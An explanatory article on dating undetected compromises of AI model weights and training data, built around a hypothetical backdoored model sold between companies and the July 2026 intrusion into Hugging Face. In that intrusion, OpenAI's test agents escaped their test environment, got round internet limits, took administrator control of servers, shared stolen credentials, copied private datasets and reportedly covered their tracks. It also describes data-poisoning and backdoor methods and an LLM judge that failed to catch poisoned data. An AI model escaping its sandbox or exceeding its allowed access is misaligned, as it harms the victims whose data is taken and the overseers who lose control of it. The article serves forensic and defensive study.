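# Forensic dating of undetected compromises of AI model weights and training data

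## How AI models are built and what traces each stage leaves

Forensic dating of an AI compromise means establishing when the compromise began. A compromise is accessing, copying or altering a model, its training data or the systems that produce them without authorisation. Dating is hard mainly when nobody noticed the compromise at the time, which happens easily when tampering gives no outward sign for months. Investigators then have to reason backwards from what remains of the model's development, such as datasets, saved copies, logs and test reports.

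In a hypothetical case, a small laboratory trains a language model, and in June its owners sell the company, including the model. In December, an engineer at the new owner finds that the model writes code with a security hole whenever a prompt contains a certain odd string of characters. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the string that activates it is its trigger. The buyer thinks someone planted the backdoor before the sale and wants money back. The seller replies that the model passed every test in June, so the intruder must have come after the sale. Both explanations fit what the engineer found. The backdoor could have come from a web page that the laboratory downloaded two years earlier, a file of training examples that an employee edited in April, or a file that someone swapped on a server in September.

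### From web pages to a working model

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the small processing units of a neural network. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training software feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. An investigator therefore can't identify a line in the file as the backdoor, as a programmer could in ordinary code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, see this as a reason why tampering may be harder to deal with in AI than in ordinary software.

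Developers first collect training data, much of it from the public internet, where an attacker can tamper with it without access to the laboratory. Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes one cheap method. Publishers of datasets may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and put new material there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, at about $60.

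The absolute number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a real case in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training, and users could then get past the model's safety limits. Such attacks complicate dating because a dataset's list of web addresses stays the same while the pages at those addresses change. The relevant date is the day of the download, and the best evidence is the raw download itself, if anyone kept it.

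Developers next prepare the data by removing duplicates, filtering out unwanted material, labelling examples and converting everything into tokens, the numbered fragments that a model reads. An intruder who already has access can alter the data after the filters have run. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave, lists what may survive from this stage: partly prepared versions of the data, the scripts that processed it, records held by outside labelling firms, and the operating system's traces of programs run and files changed.

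Two practices described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) show how this evidence can mislead. The paper covers a family of models from Swiss public institutions that publish nearly everything about how they train them. The team converts images and audio into tokens once and reuses the result in later training runs, so an alteration to the stored tokens would enter every run that reused them, perhaps long after the intruder had gone. The team also honours website owners' opt-outs retroactively by removing material from older crawls, so two versions of the same dataset can differ with no intruder involved.

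Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine it with smaller, chosen datasets and feedback on its answers. During both phases they save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at known points. Apertus 1.5, for example, began from the weights of Apertus 1.0, which the team released in September 2025. The smaller model then trained on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on about 2 trillion, and both went through several rounds of post-training. Xu and colleagues have published major intermediate checkpoints, a separate repository for each post-training stage, and reproducible versions of the datasets. Someone who suspected a backdoor in Apertus could therefore test each stage in turn. Few developers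 publish this much, so investigators of other models depend on what the company saved for itself.

An attacker has more precise options during training than during data collection, but usually needs inside access. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne argue that an insider can study the filters and write examples that get past them. Outsiders can still interfere where a company trains on its users' ratings, by rewarding bad answers. Inspecting the data afterwards may not help much. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as a judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Crude edits to the weights are easier to detect. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's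 error, which stands out against the figures that developers routinely log with each checkpoint.

The laboratory may also have started from somebody else's model. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived both fine-tuning by the next developer and additional safety training. The backdoor in the invented case may therefore have come with the base model and be older than the laboratory's own work, a possibility neither party has raised.

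Finally, developers add an interface and filters for inputs and outputs, then put the model on servers or release it for download. At this point an intruder can replace the whole file with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. The standard check is to compare the running model's hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes, with the hash of the approved checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne consider such checks, together with signed checkpoints, the most promising defence against a swap. But a hash contains no date, and a mismatch suggests tampering only if someone recorded the earlier hash and the company made no legitimate changes in between.

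Using a model leaves many traces, such as prompts, answers, log files and billing records. Building also rarely ends when use begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the stages overlap, that different developers sometimes carry them out, and that companies often keep fine-tuning a model after release. In the invented case, the buyer may well have done so between June and December. If so, the compromise could have come from the buyer's own updates as well as from anything the seller did.

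### Theft and tampering

All of these are ways of changing a model. Stealing a model is different, and an investigator should look for evidence of it in different places. Banerjee and Aarne use a standard distinction from information security, in which stealing weights breaches confidentiality and planting a backdoor breaches integrity.

Model weights are easy to steal in the sense that they can be isolated as a single digital artifact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread over documents, code, conversations and people's heads and generally cannot be isolated in this way. A thief who copies the weights file leaves the original unchanged. Its hash still matches and the model behaves as before, so examining the laboratory's own copy reveals nothing about the theft. The evidence has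 to come from records of who opened or moved the file, or from the stolen copy if it turns up.

In model extraction, an attacker without access to the weights file sends the model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or build an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that this method cannot produce an exact copy, although an imitation that performs about as well may be feasible. The relevant traces of such an attack would be in the query logs.

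Tampering changes the data, the training settings or the weights, so an earlier copy can in principle be compared with a later one, but it is hard to recognise which differences are tampering. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) stress in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, that backdoors stay dormant in normal testing until the trigger appears. The seller's clean tests from June are therefore weak evidence that the model had no backdoor then. The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a wrong shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can potentially exploit these just like planted ones. The seller could therefore also argue that nobody planted anything. An odd string that reliably produces one specific security hole looks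 deliberate, but the buyer would still have to show that someone planted it, and if nobody did, there is no date to find.

### The forensic study of AI systems

Disputes like this one need methods that hold up in court, and the attempt to define them is recent. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) gave what they called the first working definition of the field, describing it as the tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They wanted to use it to determine what sequence of events led to a failure, whether malice was involved, who was responsible, where the failure took place and whether anyone could have prevented it. They divided the field into branches that examine training, the underlying hardware and software, the surrounding application and the model itself.

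Parts of that scheme are directly relevant to dating. Baggili and Behzadan wanted investigators to have a dataset's modification history because it can help identify deliberate manipulation and the people behind it. For authenticating a model, they considered hashing more reliable than watermarks (identifying marks that a developer trains into the model), which others can forge or damage. They also assessed the new field against the US courts' test for scientific evidence, under which a judge considers factors such as whether a method has a known error rate. However, their definition starts from failures, so it leaves out the copying of a model's weights, which does not make the model fail.

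Staeves and colleagues make a related criticism, that the definition omits cases where an AI system serves as evidence without having failed. They propose the Forensic AI Life Cycle (FALC), organised by where evidence originates. They began with 20 existing descriptions of the AI life cycle, none made for investigators, and broke these into steps. For each step, they searched the literature for direct or implied mentions of traces it leaves, stopping once at least three more relevant publications had added nothing new. They then grouped the steps by the kind of evidence produced, which gave seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, model integration, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order because Staeves and colleagues feared that arrows between them would lead investigators to ignore later stages once a crime seemed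 to belong to an earlier one.

They went on to pair questions that an investigator might ask with the evidence that could answer them, and rated each pairing twice, once for obtaining the evidence and once for analysing it. "Established" means that existing techniques suffice, "adapt" that they need modification, and "new" that adequate ones do not yet exist. These are the ratings that matter most for a hidden compromise:

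| Question | Main evidence | Obtaining it | Analysing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did abnormal behaviour first occur? | Test results, audits, user feedback, backups, version history | Established | Established |
| What state was the data in when acquired? | Raw data, inspections, storage, access logs | Established | Adapt |
| Did anyone modify the data during preparation? | Prepared and half-prepared data, processing scripts, operating system traces | Established | Adapt |
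| The same question | AI systems that generated or labelled data, and their inputs | Adapt | New |
| Did anyone modify the training settings, and to what effect? | Settings, training metrics, checkpoints, final model | Established | New |
| Did anyone replace the model during deployment? | Deployment scripts, packaged software, hosting agreements | Established | Established |
| Is this model the result of theft? | Final model, base model, checkpoints, training records | Adapt | New |

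The first row helps the buyer and seller less than it seems to, because it concerns when a behaviour first occurred, and a planted backdoor may show no behaviour until someone supplies the trigger. If nobody typed the odd string before December, the tests, audits and user complaints from June contain nothing about it. Backups and version histories are more useful, because an investigator who now knows the trigger can try it on an old copy. The row on theft is also narrower than it seems, since it covers only whether a suspect model derives from a stolen one, not when the copying took place.

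Staeves and colleagues say that assigning the ratings involves judgement, and they have not measured how often any of the techniques gives the right answer, so the ratings are not success rates either. They tried the scheme on a single case, the US investigation of a crash involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars, and all 30 pieces of AI-related evidence fitted into it. But 26 of the 30 belong to governance and quality assurance, most of them policies and procedures, and the other four belong to use. None comes from data acquisition, data preparation, model development or deployment, which are the stages where someone would poison a dataset or swap a model. The trial shows that the scheme can organise an investigation, but it hardly tests the scheme on a compromise like the one in the invented case.

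Their practical advice still seems sound. They would start with governance records such as audit results and version histories, because these need no special techniques and often help date evidence found elsewhere. They would often examine the model itself last, since its properties rarely show whether someone put them there on purpose. They also warn that several parties usually build an AI system, so the evidence may be held by a labelling firm or a hosting company under another country's law. FALC leaves out the retirement of old systems, on the ground that deletion logs and certificates of destruction mostly raise questions about people hiding evidence. This omission is unfortunate when a compromise surfaces six months after a sale, because the new owner may by then have shut down the servers on which the model was trained.

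## Which date counts as the start of a compromise

Even if investigators recover good records from the old servers, the buyer and the seller can still disagree about when the compromise began, because they may be dating different events. An attack on an AI company happens in steps, which can be months apart. "The date of the compromise" could refer to any of ten events, which usually happen in the order below. The dates on the right are for the invented case, assuming that the April explanation is correct and that the person who edited the training examples was an intruder using an employee's account.

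| Candidate date | What happens | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness appears | An opening exists, whether or not anyone knows of it | January: an employee reuses an old password on the file server |
| First probing | Someone tests the systems without getting in | February |
| Initial access | The intruder first gets into a system | 3 March |
| Access to the model or data | The intruder reaches the weights or the training files | 20 March |
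| First copying or alteration | The intruder takes or changes something | April |
| Training on altered data | The developer's own software builds the change into the weights | May |
| Release of the affected model | Other people begin to use it | July |
| First harmful use | Someone supplies the trigger and the model does damage | October |
| Detection | Somebody notices | December |
| Disclosure | Those affected, or the public, learn of it | The following January |

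The June sale falls between training and release. The buyer can truthfully say that the intruder was inside by March, and the seller that nobody was harmed before October. When the trouble "first occurred" depends on which row is meant, so a useful finding has to name the event as well as the day.

A compromise normally starts with initial access, because unauthorised access is enough for a compromise even before the intruder copies or alters anything. A weakness alone is not a compromise, since nobody may ever use it. Probing is not a compromise either, although it often leaves the oldest trace of a person who later got in. When an intruder enters another system first, each system has its own start date. Someone who breaks into the office mail system in March and reaches the training servers in June has compromised the mail system since March and the AI systems since June. Detection and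 disclosure come later, but outsiders often know no other dates and treat them as the start.

Some compromises lack some of the ten events or have them in a different order. If a thief copies the weights, there is no altered data for the developer to train on. If someone swapped the model file on a server in September, the alteration came after the release. An attacker who poisons a public web page skips initial access.

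### The dating interval

Investigators rarely find a record of the exact moment a compromise began, but they can usually establish the earliest and latest possible start. The earliest is the last point at which they can show that the compromise had not yet happened, and the latest is the first sign of the intruder. The span between the two is the dating interval.

Suppose the laboratory made a backup every fortnight. The 2 April copy of the training file contains the original examples, and the 16 April copy contains the altered ones. The intruder therefore first changed the file between those two backups. An investigator could easily mistake 16 April for the date of the tampering, because that is the date on the altered copy.

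One reliable trace is enough to set the late limit, but the early limit requires positive evidence that something was absent. Suppose the file server's access log goes back only to 10 March, and the intruder appears in its first hour. Then initial access happened no later than 10 March, but the log sets no early limit. The true date, 3 March, is before the log begins.

Each of the ten events has its own interval, but their order lets one interval tighten another. Suppose access happened at time *a*, between *a*₁ and *a*₂, and alteration at time *b*, between *b*₁ and *b*₂. An intruder has to get in before changing anything, so *a* can be no later than the smaller of *a*₂ and *b*₂, and *b* no earlier than the larger of *a*₁ and *b*₁. In the example, if the access log had disappeared, the altered backup would still prove that the intruder was inside by 16 April. If the server were known to be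 clean on 1 March, this intruder could not have altered anything before then. However, the clean file of 2 April is no evidence that the server was clean that day, since the intruder may have been inside for weeks, only reading files.

Dwell time is the period from the first known evidence of an intrusion to its detection. It is counted from the late limit, the latest date the intrusion could have begun, so it is a minimum. It grows whenever someone finds an older trace.

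### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and datasets, is one of the few public cases with enough detail to test these definitions. The intruders were AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills, and they seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. They copied private datasets, credentials and source code, but Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models. The case is closer to a breach of ordinary systems than to a theft of weights or the poisoning of training data, but it poses the same difficulty in choosing a date.

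Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gave no start date. The company wrote only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the intrusion had spread over a weekend. Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder, then gave Reuters the dates 11 to 13 July, which appeared in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The same story dated the agents' attempt to break out of OpenAI's test environment to around 9 July. Hugging Face's later timeline, summarised in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the start of the relevant events to 8 July, but it includes warning signs from May, and its chronology begins in April.

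Most of these dates are compatible. The agents entered Hugging Face's own systems on 11 July. The action of 9 July is the earliest that Hugging Face could recover, and it comes from the logs of a machine outside both companies that the agents used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved those logs while it was stopping the intrusion and matched them to its own. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the company later corrected its wording to distinguish the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

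The chronology also covers more than one victim. OpenAI's agents first violated the rules of OpenAI's own network, mostly by misusing an internal server that supplied software packages to test machines, and later broke into other networks. All times are UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could count as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | Agents write their first known file to OpenAI's package server | First misuse of the server (OpenAI) |
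| 13 May | Agents use Hugging Face user accounts and probe the site | First probing (Hugging Face); initial access (the account holders) |
| 26 May | Agents get round the limits on internet access; around this time, staff notice | Access beyond what OpenAI allowed; a first detection (OpenAI) |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator control of the package server | Initial access as administrator (OpenAI) |
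| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Detection (OpenAI) |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after the server fails | Detection (OpenAI) |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt package server online | Possible clean point (OpenAI) |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | Start of the July campaign |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face recovered | First known trace on the outside machine |
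| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face user credentials | Initial access (the account holders) |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal information from a Hugging Face server | Initial access (Hugging Face) |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | Initial access, on a narrower definition |
| 12 July | Agents copy private datasets | First copying of customers' data |
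| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered | End of the known campaign |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | Disclosure (Hugging Face) |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert | Detection (OpenAI) |
| 20 July | The two companies match their evidence | Attribution |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its own models as the cause | Disclosure (OpenAI) |

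Initial access at Hugging Face can defensibly be dated to at least two times on the same day. At 04:38 the agents got a server to return confidential settings, and eleven and a half hours later they ran commands on a server. The earlier time is the better choice because the agents were already reading data they had no right to see. The gap is too short to matter much in most disputes, but these agents worked fast. By OpenAI's account, they went from running code on a single machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Slower intruders could take months to get from reading confidential settings to running commands.

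It is harder to settle when OpenAI detected the compromise. Metz and Stone wrote, based on the August report, that the company had known since late May that models were getting onto the open internet, because an internal team had spotted it. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that staff also investigated the June alert, traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. None of this can have been detection of the intrusion into Hugging Face, which had not happened yet. Even the alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems. The company found the connection to Hugging Face a day later and announced it in its public statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

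Dwell time varies greatly with the choice of endpoints. At Hugging Face it was about two days, counting from the first internal access to 13 July, when according to Dubach the company cut the agents off. At OpenAI it was 90 days from the first known file to the July alert, or about eleven and a half days if the count starts when internet access resumed on 8 July. Treating the staff's observation in late May as detection gives about 36 days from the same first file. None of these figures is wrong, but readers can't tell from the number alone which events it connects.

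The package server provides an interval for dating a compromise. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running at 01:16 on 6 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July. If the rebuilt server was clean, they found their new way out within that span of just under 47 hours. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed at 12:56 on 6 July, but they don't narrow the interval, because they don't show that every other route was closed. The start of the interval is not entirely certain either. Agents were already exchanging messages on a second package server by 17 June, according to OpenAI's chronology, and rebuilding one server does not prove that the surrounding environment was clean.

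The agents had entered Hugging Face's servers by 04:38 on 11 July at the latest. They had uploaded the file they used for this entry at 04:35, so entry by that route began within those three minutes. The same interval dates their first entry by any route only if this route was the first. Setting an early limit without that assumption would require showing that the servers were free of the agents at a definite earlier time. Finding no breach in the traces from May is weaker evidence than that.

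The companies' records also differ on a smaller point. Dubach gives 04:01 on 9 July as Hugging Face's time for the first command that the agents ran with full control of the outside machine. OpenAI's chronology lists their first code execution on what is apparently the same machine at 08:30, and their first confirmed full control at 11:34. OpenAI marks many of its entries "first confirmed", meaning the first instance it could confirm. The companies may be describing different actions. If they aren't, and if both clocks were accurate, the start was no later than the earlier time, whichever company recorded it.

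More of these dates may change. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reported that OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for other incidents and expected the work to take months. The probing of 13 May shows how a date can change, since an outside researcher recognised its extent only in September, after OpenAI had published its report.

### One compromise or several

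The researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them from 13 May to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, quotes two outside experts who agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. If they are right, the same company's agents were testing the same target two months before the July break-in. This is not enough to move the start of the intrusion to May, because neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing led to a breach or formed part of the July incident. OpenAI also attributes linked activity on 26 May, when agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials, to an unrelated research project.

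Two events belong to one compromise if the later one used something that the earlier one took from the victim or left in the victim's systems, such as a password, a hidden account, an altered file or an open connection. If the later event could have happened in the same way without the earlier one, they are separate compromises, even if one party was behind both. Resemblance between events helps to identify an intruder, but it is a poor way to decide where an intrusion begins.

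The two companies relied on evidence of roughly this kind on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI concluded from this match only that the companies might be dealing with the same incident. The evidence for a common incident grew stronger when Hugging Face reported that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. OpenAI's caution about the match was sensible because two strangers can find the same leaked password. A shared credential links two events only if there is reason to think that one party got it from the other, or that both got it from the same theft.

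On this test the July intrusion was a single compromise, although it involved many agents running on two different models in separate test runs. The agents shared stolen credentials through an improvised message board on the package server, and one used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a Hugging Face dataset. On present evidence, the May probing was separate. If it emerged that the July agents had used, for example, the May agents' map of Hugging Face's network, the probing would belong to the same chain of events, but the company's systems would still have been compromised only from July.

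It seems better to leave acquired skill out of the test and keep May and July apart, even though the events of the spring may have made those of July more likely. OpenAI says that the research agents active on 8 July had gone through training during the period when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. Sabin adds that training sometimes rewarded agents for using such unintended methods. In that sense, July did depend on the spring. But if a burglar learns to pick locks in May and robs a house in July, the robbery still starts in July. If skill counted, nearly every intrusion would have to be dated from when the intruder learned the necessary skills. The spring events matter a great deal to the separate question of whether OpenAI could have prevented the break-in.

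The dates must also concern the same victim. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites* reported an analysis by the security firm Asymmetric Security that dated the agents' activity against Australian government sites and other public bodies to between March and September. That activity began before any known activity at Hugging Face, but it doesn't change Hugging Face's start date. For the same reason, the people whose accounts the agents used in May have an earlier start date than the platform that hosted those accounts.

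#### A password stolen one year and used the next

Suppose someone obtains an employee's password in 2025 and first uses it to log in to the laboratory's training server in 2026. The start date of the compromise depends on where the password came from. If the thief took it from the training server itself, the compromise began in 2025, because the later login relied on that intrusion. The date stays the same despite the year of inactivity, and even if the thief sold the password to somebody else. If the thief took it from an unrelated shopping site where the employee used the same password, the compromise began with the first login in 2026, because the theft created a weakness but nobody had yet accessed the laboratory's systems.

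Accidental leaks belong in the same category as the shopping site. The 14 user credentials that the agents shared on 10 July had been in a public dataset, and on 9 July agents found credentials for another company's service in a public archive of pasted text. OpenAI dates the discoveries, but it would also help to know when the owners exposed the credentials, because that is the earliest anyone could have gained access by this route. Anybody could have used the credentials from then until the owner cancelled them, which is a reason to check whether others did.

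#### Two unrelated intruders in one system

In the invented case, the April edit to the training file and the September swap of the model file could both be real compromises by unconnected intruders. An investigator who assumed a single intruder would report one compromise lasting from April to September, which would give the wrong start date for the second intruder and falsely imply continuous access. Each intruder needs a separate interval. A trace that either intruder could have left can't set the late limit for a particular one, but it does prove that someone was inside by the date of the trace.

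In the intermediate case, a second intruder uses what the first left behind. This happened at OpenAI on 19 July. Agents running on a different model, in a separate test, found material for forging administrator credentials that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used it to regain control. By the test of dependence, this continued the earlier compromise, since the second group could not have got in that way if someone had removed the material and replaced the key. However, the intruder was different and first gained access on 19 July. A report on such a case should give the start of the earlier compromise, to help decide which systems to distrust, and the date the second intruder arrived, to help decide who did what.

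#### Poison older than the laboratory

Suppose someone publishes a poisoned web page in 2023, and a laboratory founded in 2024 downloads it in 2025 and trains on it. The laboratory's compromise began in 2025, when the page entered its training data. It can't have begun in 2023, because the laboratory, its dataset and its model didn't exist yet. Publication is one of four dates that a poisoned document can have, and here it serves as an early limit on when the compromise began, because the laboratory can't have collected the page before it was published.

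If ten laboratories download the page, there are ten compromises with a common source and possibly ten start dates, because none of them depended on what happened at another laboratory. The same applies to a backdoor in a base model that someone else developed. The original developer's compromise may be years old, but the compromise of a laboratory that built on the model starts on the day it took the copy. In the invented case, the seller could therefore have owned a compromised model from its first day in business, even if no intruder ever entered its systems.

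## What system records can show and when they run out

The limits of a dating interval mostly come from records that computers keep for everyday reasons, such as login histories and backups. Many of these records last only a few months. Suppose that in the invented case the engineer found the backdoor on 1 December and the company kept its logs for 90 days. The logs would go back only to 2 September. They might show someone swapping the model file later that month, but not an intruder who got in during March and edited the training examples in April. The buyer would need evidence of a compromise before the June sale, but would have no logs from that period. Because older records expire first, a late compromise is easier to support with evidence than an early one, which helps the seller in this dispute.

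The best-documented cases are breaches of ordinary systems, not of AI models. They are still informative because AI companies keep weights and training data on the same kinds of servers and cloud storage, protected by the same kinds of passwords.

### Building a timeline

Investigators begin by copying any records that are about to expire. They convert all times to one standard, usually UTC, and merge the entries from different machines into a single list. Then they look for the earliest entry they can attribute to the intruder and search the other records for anything distinctive in it, such as an account name or a network address. Each search can turn up older entries with new details to search for. When nothing older turns up, the oldest entry sets the latest date the compromise could have begun, and they look for a record that can set the earliest.

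In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) give a very small-scale example from an espionage campaign, probably Chinese, that they investigated for Google. The intruders used BRICKSTORM, malware that gives lasting remote control of a machine. In one intrusion, they targeted a server that manages virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The server's audit log shows that a new account was created at 06:45:32 and deleted at 06:58:12. Another log shows a session with full administrator control from 06:52:30 to 06:56:18. The malware file appeared during that session, at 06:53:39.

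These entries support one another. If the intruder had forged the file's creation time, the session would still suggest that the installation happened within less than four minutes. If the logs had expired, there would be only the file's creation time and no way to check it. An investigator who looked only at the server's current list of accounts would never learn that the extra account had existed.

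### What each kind of record can date

| Record | What it can date | Who could alter it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login log on a machine | Successful and failed logins | Anyone with administrator control of the machine | Often 90 days, or until the storage fills |
| Cloud management log | Changes to accounts, servers and storage areas | The cloud provider; customers generally can't edit it | 90 to 400 days by default, depending on the provider |
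| Cloud data-access log | Reading or writing of stored files | Administrators, who can switch it off | Often never recorded |
| Network traffic record | Connections between machines | Whoever controls the machine that stores it | No standard period |
| File times | The last change to a file, often also its creation | Anyone with control of the machine | Until the next change or copy |
| Malware traces | When the intruder made or installed a tool | The intruder | Until removal, or until a restart if the malware is only in memory |
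| Credential history | When someone issued, changed or cancelled a password or key | Administrators of the login system | Often as long as the account exists |
| Backup | The state of the files on a known day | Anyone who controls the backup system | Whatever the company's schedule allows |

Login logs identify the account but not the person using it. The BRICKSTORM intruders often used stolen passwords, so their logins looked like the account owners'. Yoder and colleagues therefore advise searching for behaviour that the owners would not produce, such as a firewall logging in to an employee's desktop computer, or a single email session used from several distant places. This makes the date of the intrusion less certain, because the intruder may have logged in long before the first login that looks suspicious.

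Windows servers keep a little-known record called the User Access Log, which according to Yoder and colleagues often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs. It mixes failed logins with successful ones, so an old entry may give the date of a failed attempt rather than a break-in.

#### Records in the cloud

Cloud companies divide their customers' actions into management events, such as creating a user, and data events, such as reading a file. Customers of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, automatically get a history of the past 90 days of management events, which they cannot edit, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. The history contains no data events. AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* lists retrieving a stored file among the data events, which AWS logs only if the customer asks, possibly at extra cost.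 Someone with the right permissions could therefore copy a weights file out of storage, and investigators would find no entry for it in the default history, however soon they looked.

Google's cloud service has a similar gap. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that data-access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, a data-analysis product, because they can grow very large. According to Cado Security, a forensics company, Google keeps administrative and login records for 400 days, which customers can't change, and data-access logs for 30 days by default. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* says that customers can set adjustable retention periods from one day to 3,650 days. An intruder with sufficient rights could presumably shorten them.

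If the laboratory in the invented case had used this service with its default settings, the 400-day records available on 1 December would go back to late October of the previous year. They would include the intruder's first login in March, but not the April edit to the training file. The buyer could then prove that someone had broken in before the sale, but would still have to show that the intruder changed something.

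Outside rules sometimes require companies to keep logs longer. According to a Google white paper on log management, retailers must often keep logs for at least a year, with 90 days immediately available, and financial institutions must often keep them for years.

A company usually can't buy missing records after an intrusion. In 2023, an espionage group that investigators link to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations. The US State Department noticed because it had paid for a licence that included a log of mailbox access. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, found that Microsoft could switch on this log for other victims but could not supply past entries to those without the licence. Microsoft's first reports dated the access at the Commerce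 Department to 21 June, but other audit logs it provided later moved the date back to 6 June.

Microsoft dated the start of the whole intrusion to 15 May. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. The State Department noticed the intruders on 15 June, 31 days after the published start. A start date so close to the beginning of the logs should raise suspicion. The first server that Microsoft could connect with the attack dates from about the same time, which gives the start date some independent support, but the group could have used other servers before then.

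#### Traffic and files

Network traffic records usually show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. They are valuable mainly because a different machine can store them. An intruder who controls a server can wipe its logs but may have no access to the system that records traffic at the edge of the network. In December 2024 guidance, the FBI and other agencies recommended collecting traffic records at the main points where data enters and leaves the network, and warned against relying on a device as the trusted record of its own configuration.

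A lack of suspicious activity in these records does not rule out a compromise. Yoder and colleagues recovered a copy of BRICKSTORM that intruders had installed after the victim began investigating. A timer stopped it from contacting its controllers until a fixed date months ahead, so using its first connection to date the installation would have given a date months too late.

The intruder's machines may also contain records. Hugging Face, for example, retrieved logs from the outside machine that OpenAI's agents had used. In the Microsoft case, US officials used legal process to obtain a copy of the disk of a server the intruders had rented. The State Department later found another compromised account by analysing such a server. Such evidence can outlast the victim's logs, provided the hosting company hasn't given the disk space to another customer.

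File times are convenient but easy to misread. A computer normally stores only the time of the last change to a file. If an intruder edited the training file in April and an employee corrected a typing error in May, the stored time will be from May. Copying can also give a file a new creation time, so after a company sale, the creation times on the buyer's servers may show when someone copied the files there.

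#### Malware and the SolarWinds dates

Malware can contain evidence of its own age. Intruders inserted malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the intruders had set up control servers by August 2019 and that the first altered version of the software came out in October. The earliest related copy of Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool, came from a version built in December 2019, so the intruders can't have made that copy any earlier. But they could have been inside for months with other tools, and Unit 42 said that it did not know when they first compromised the software's supply chain.

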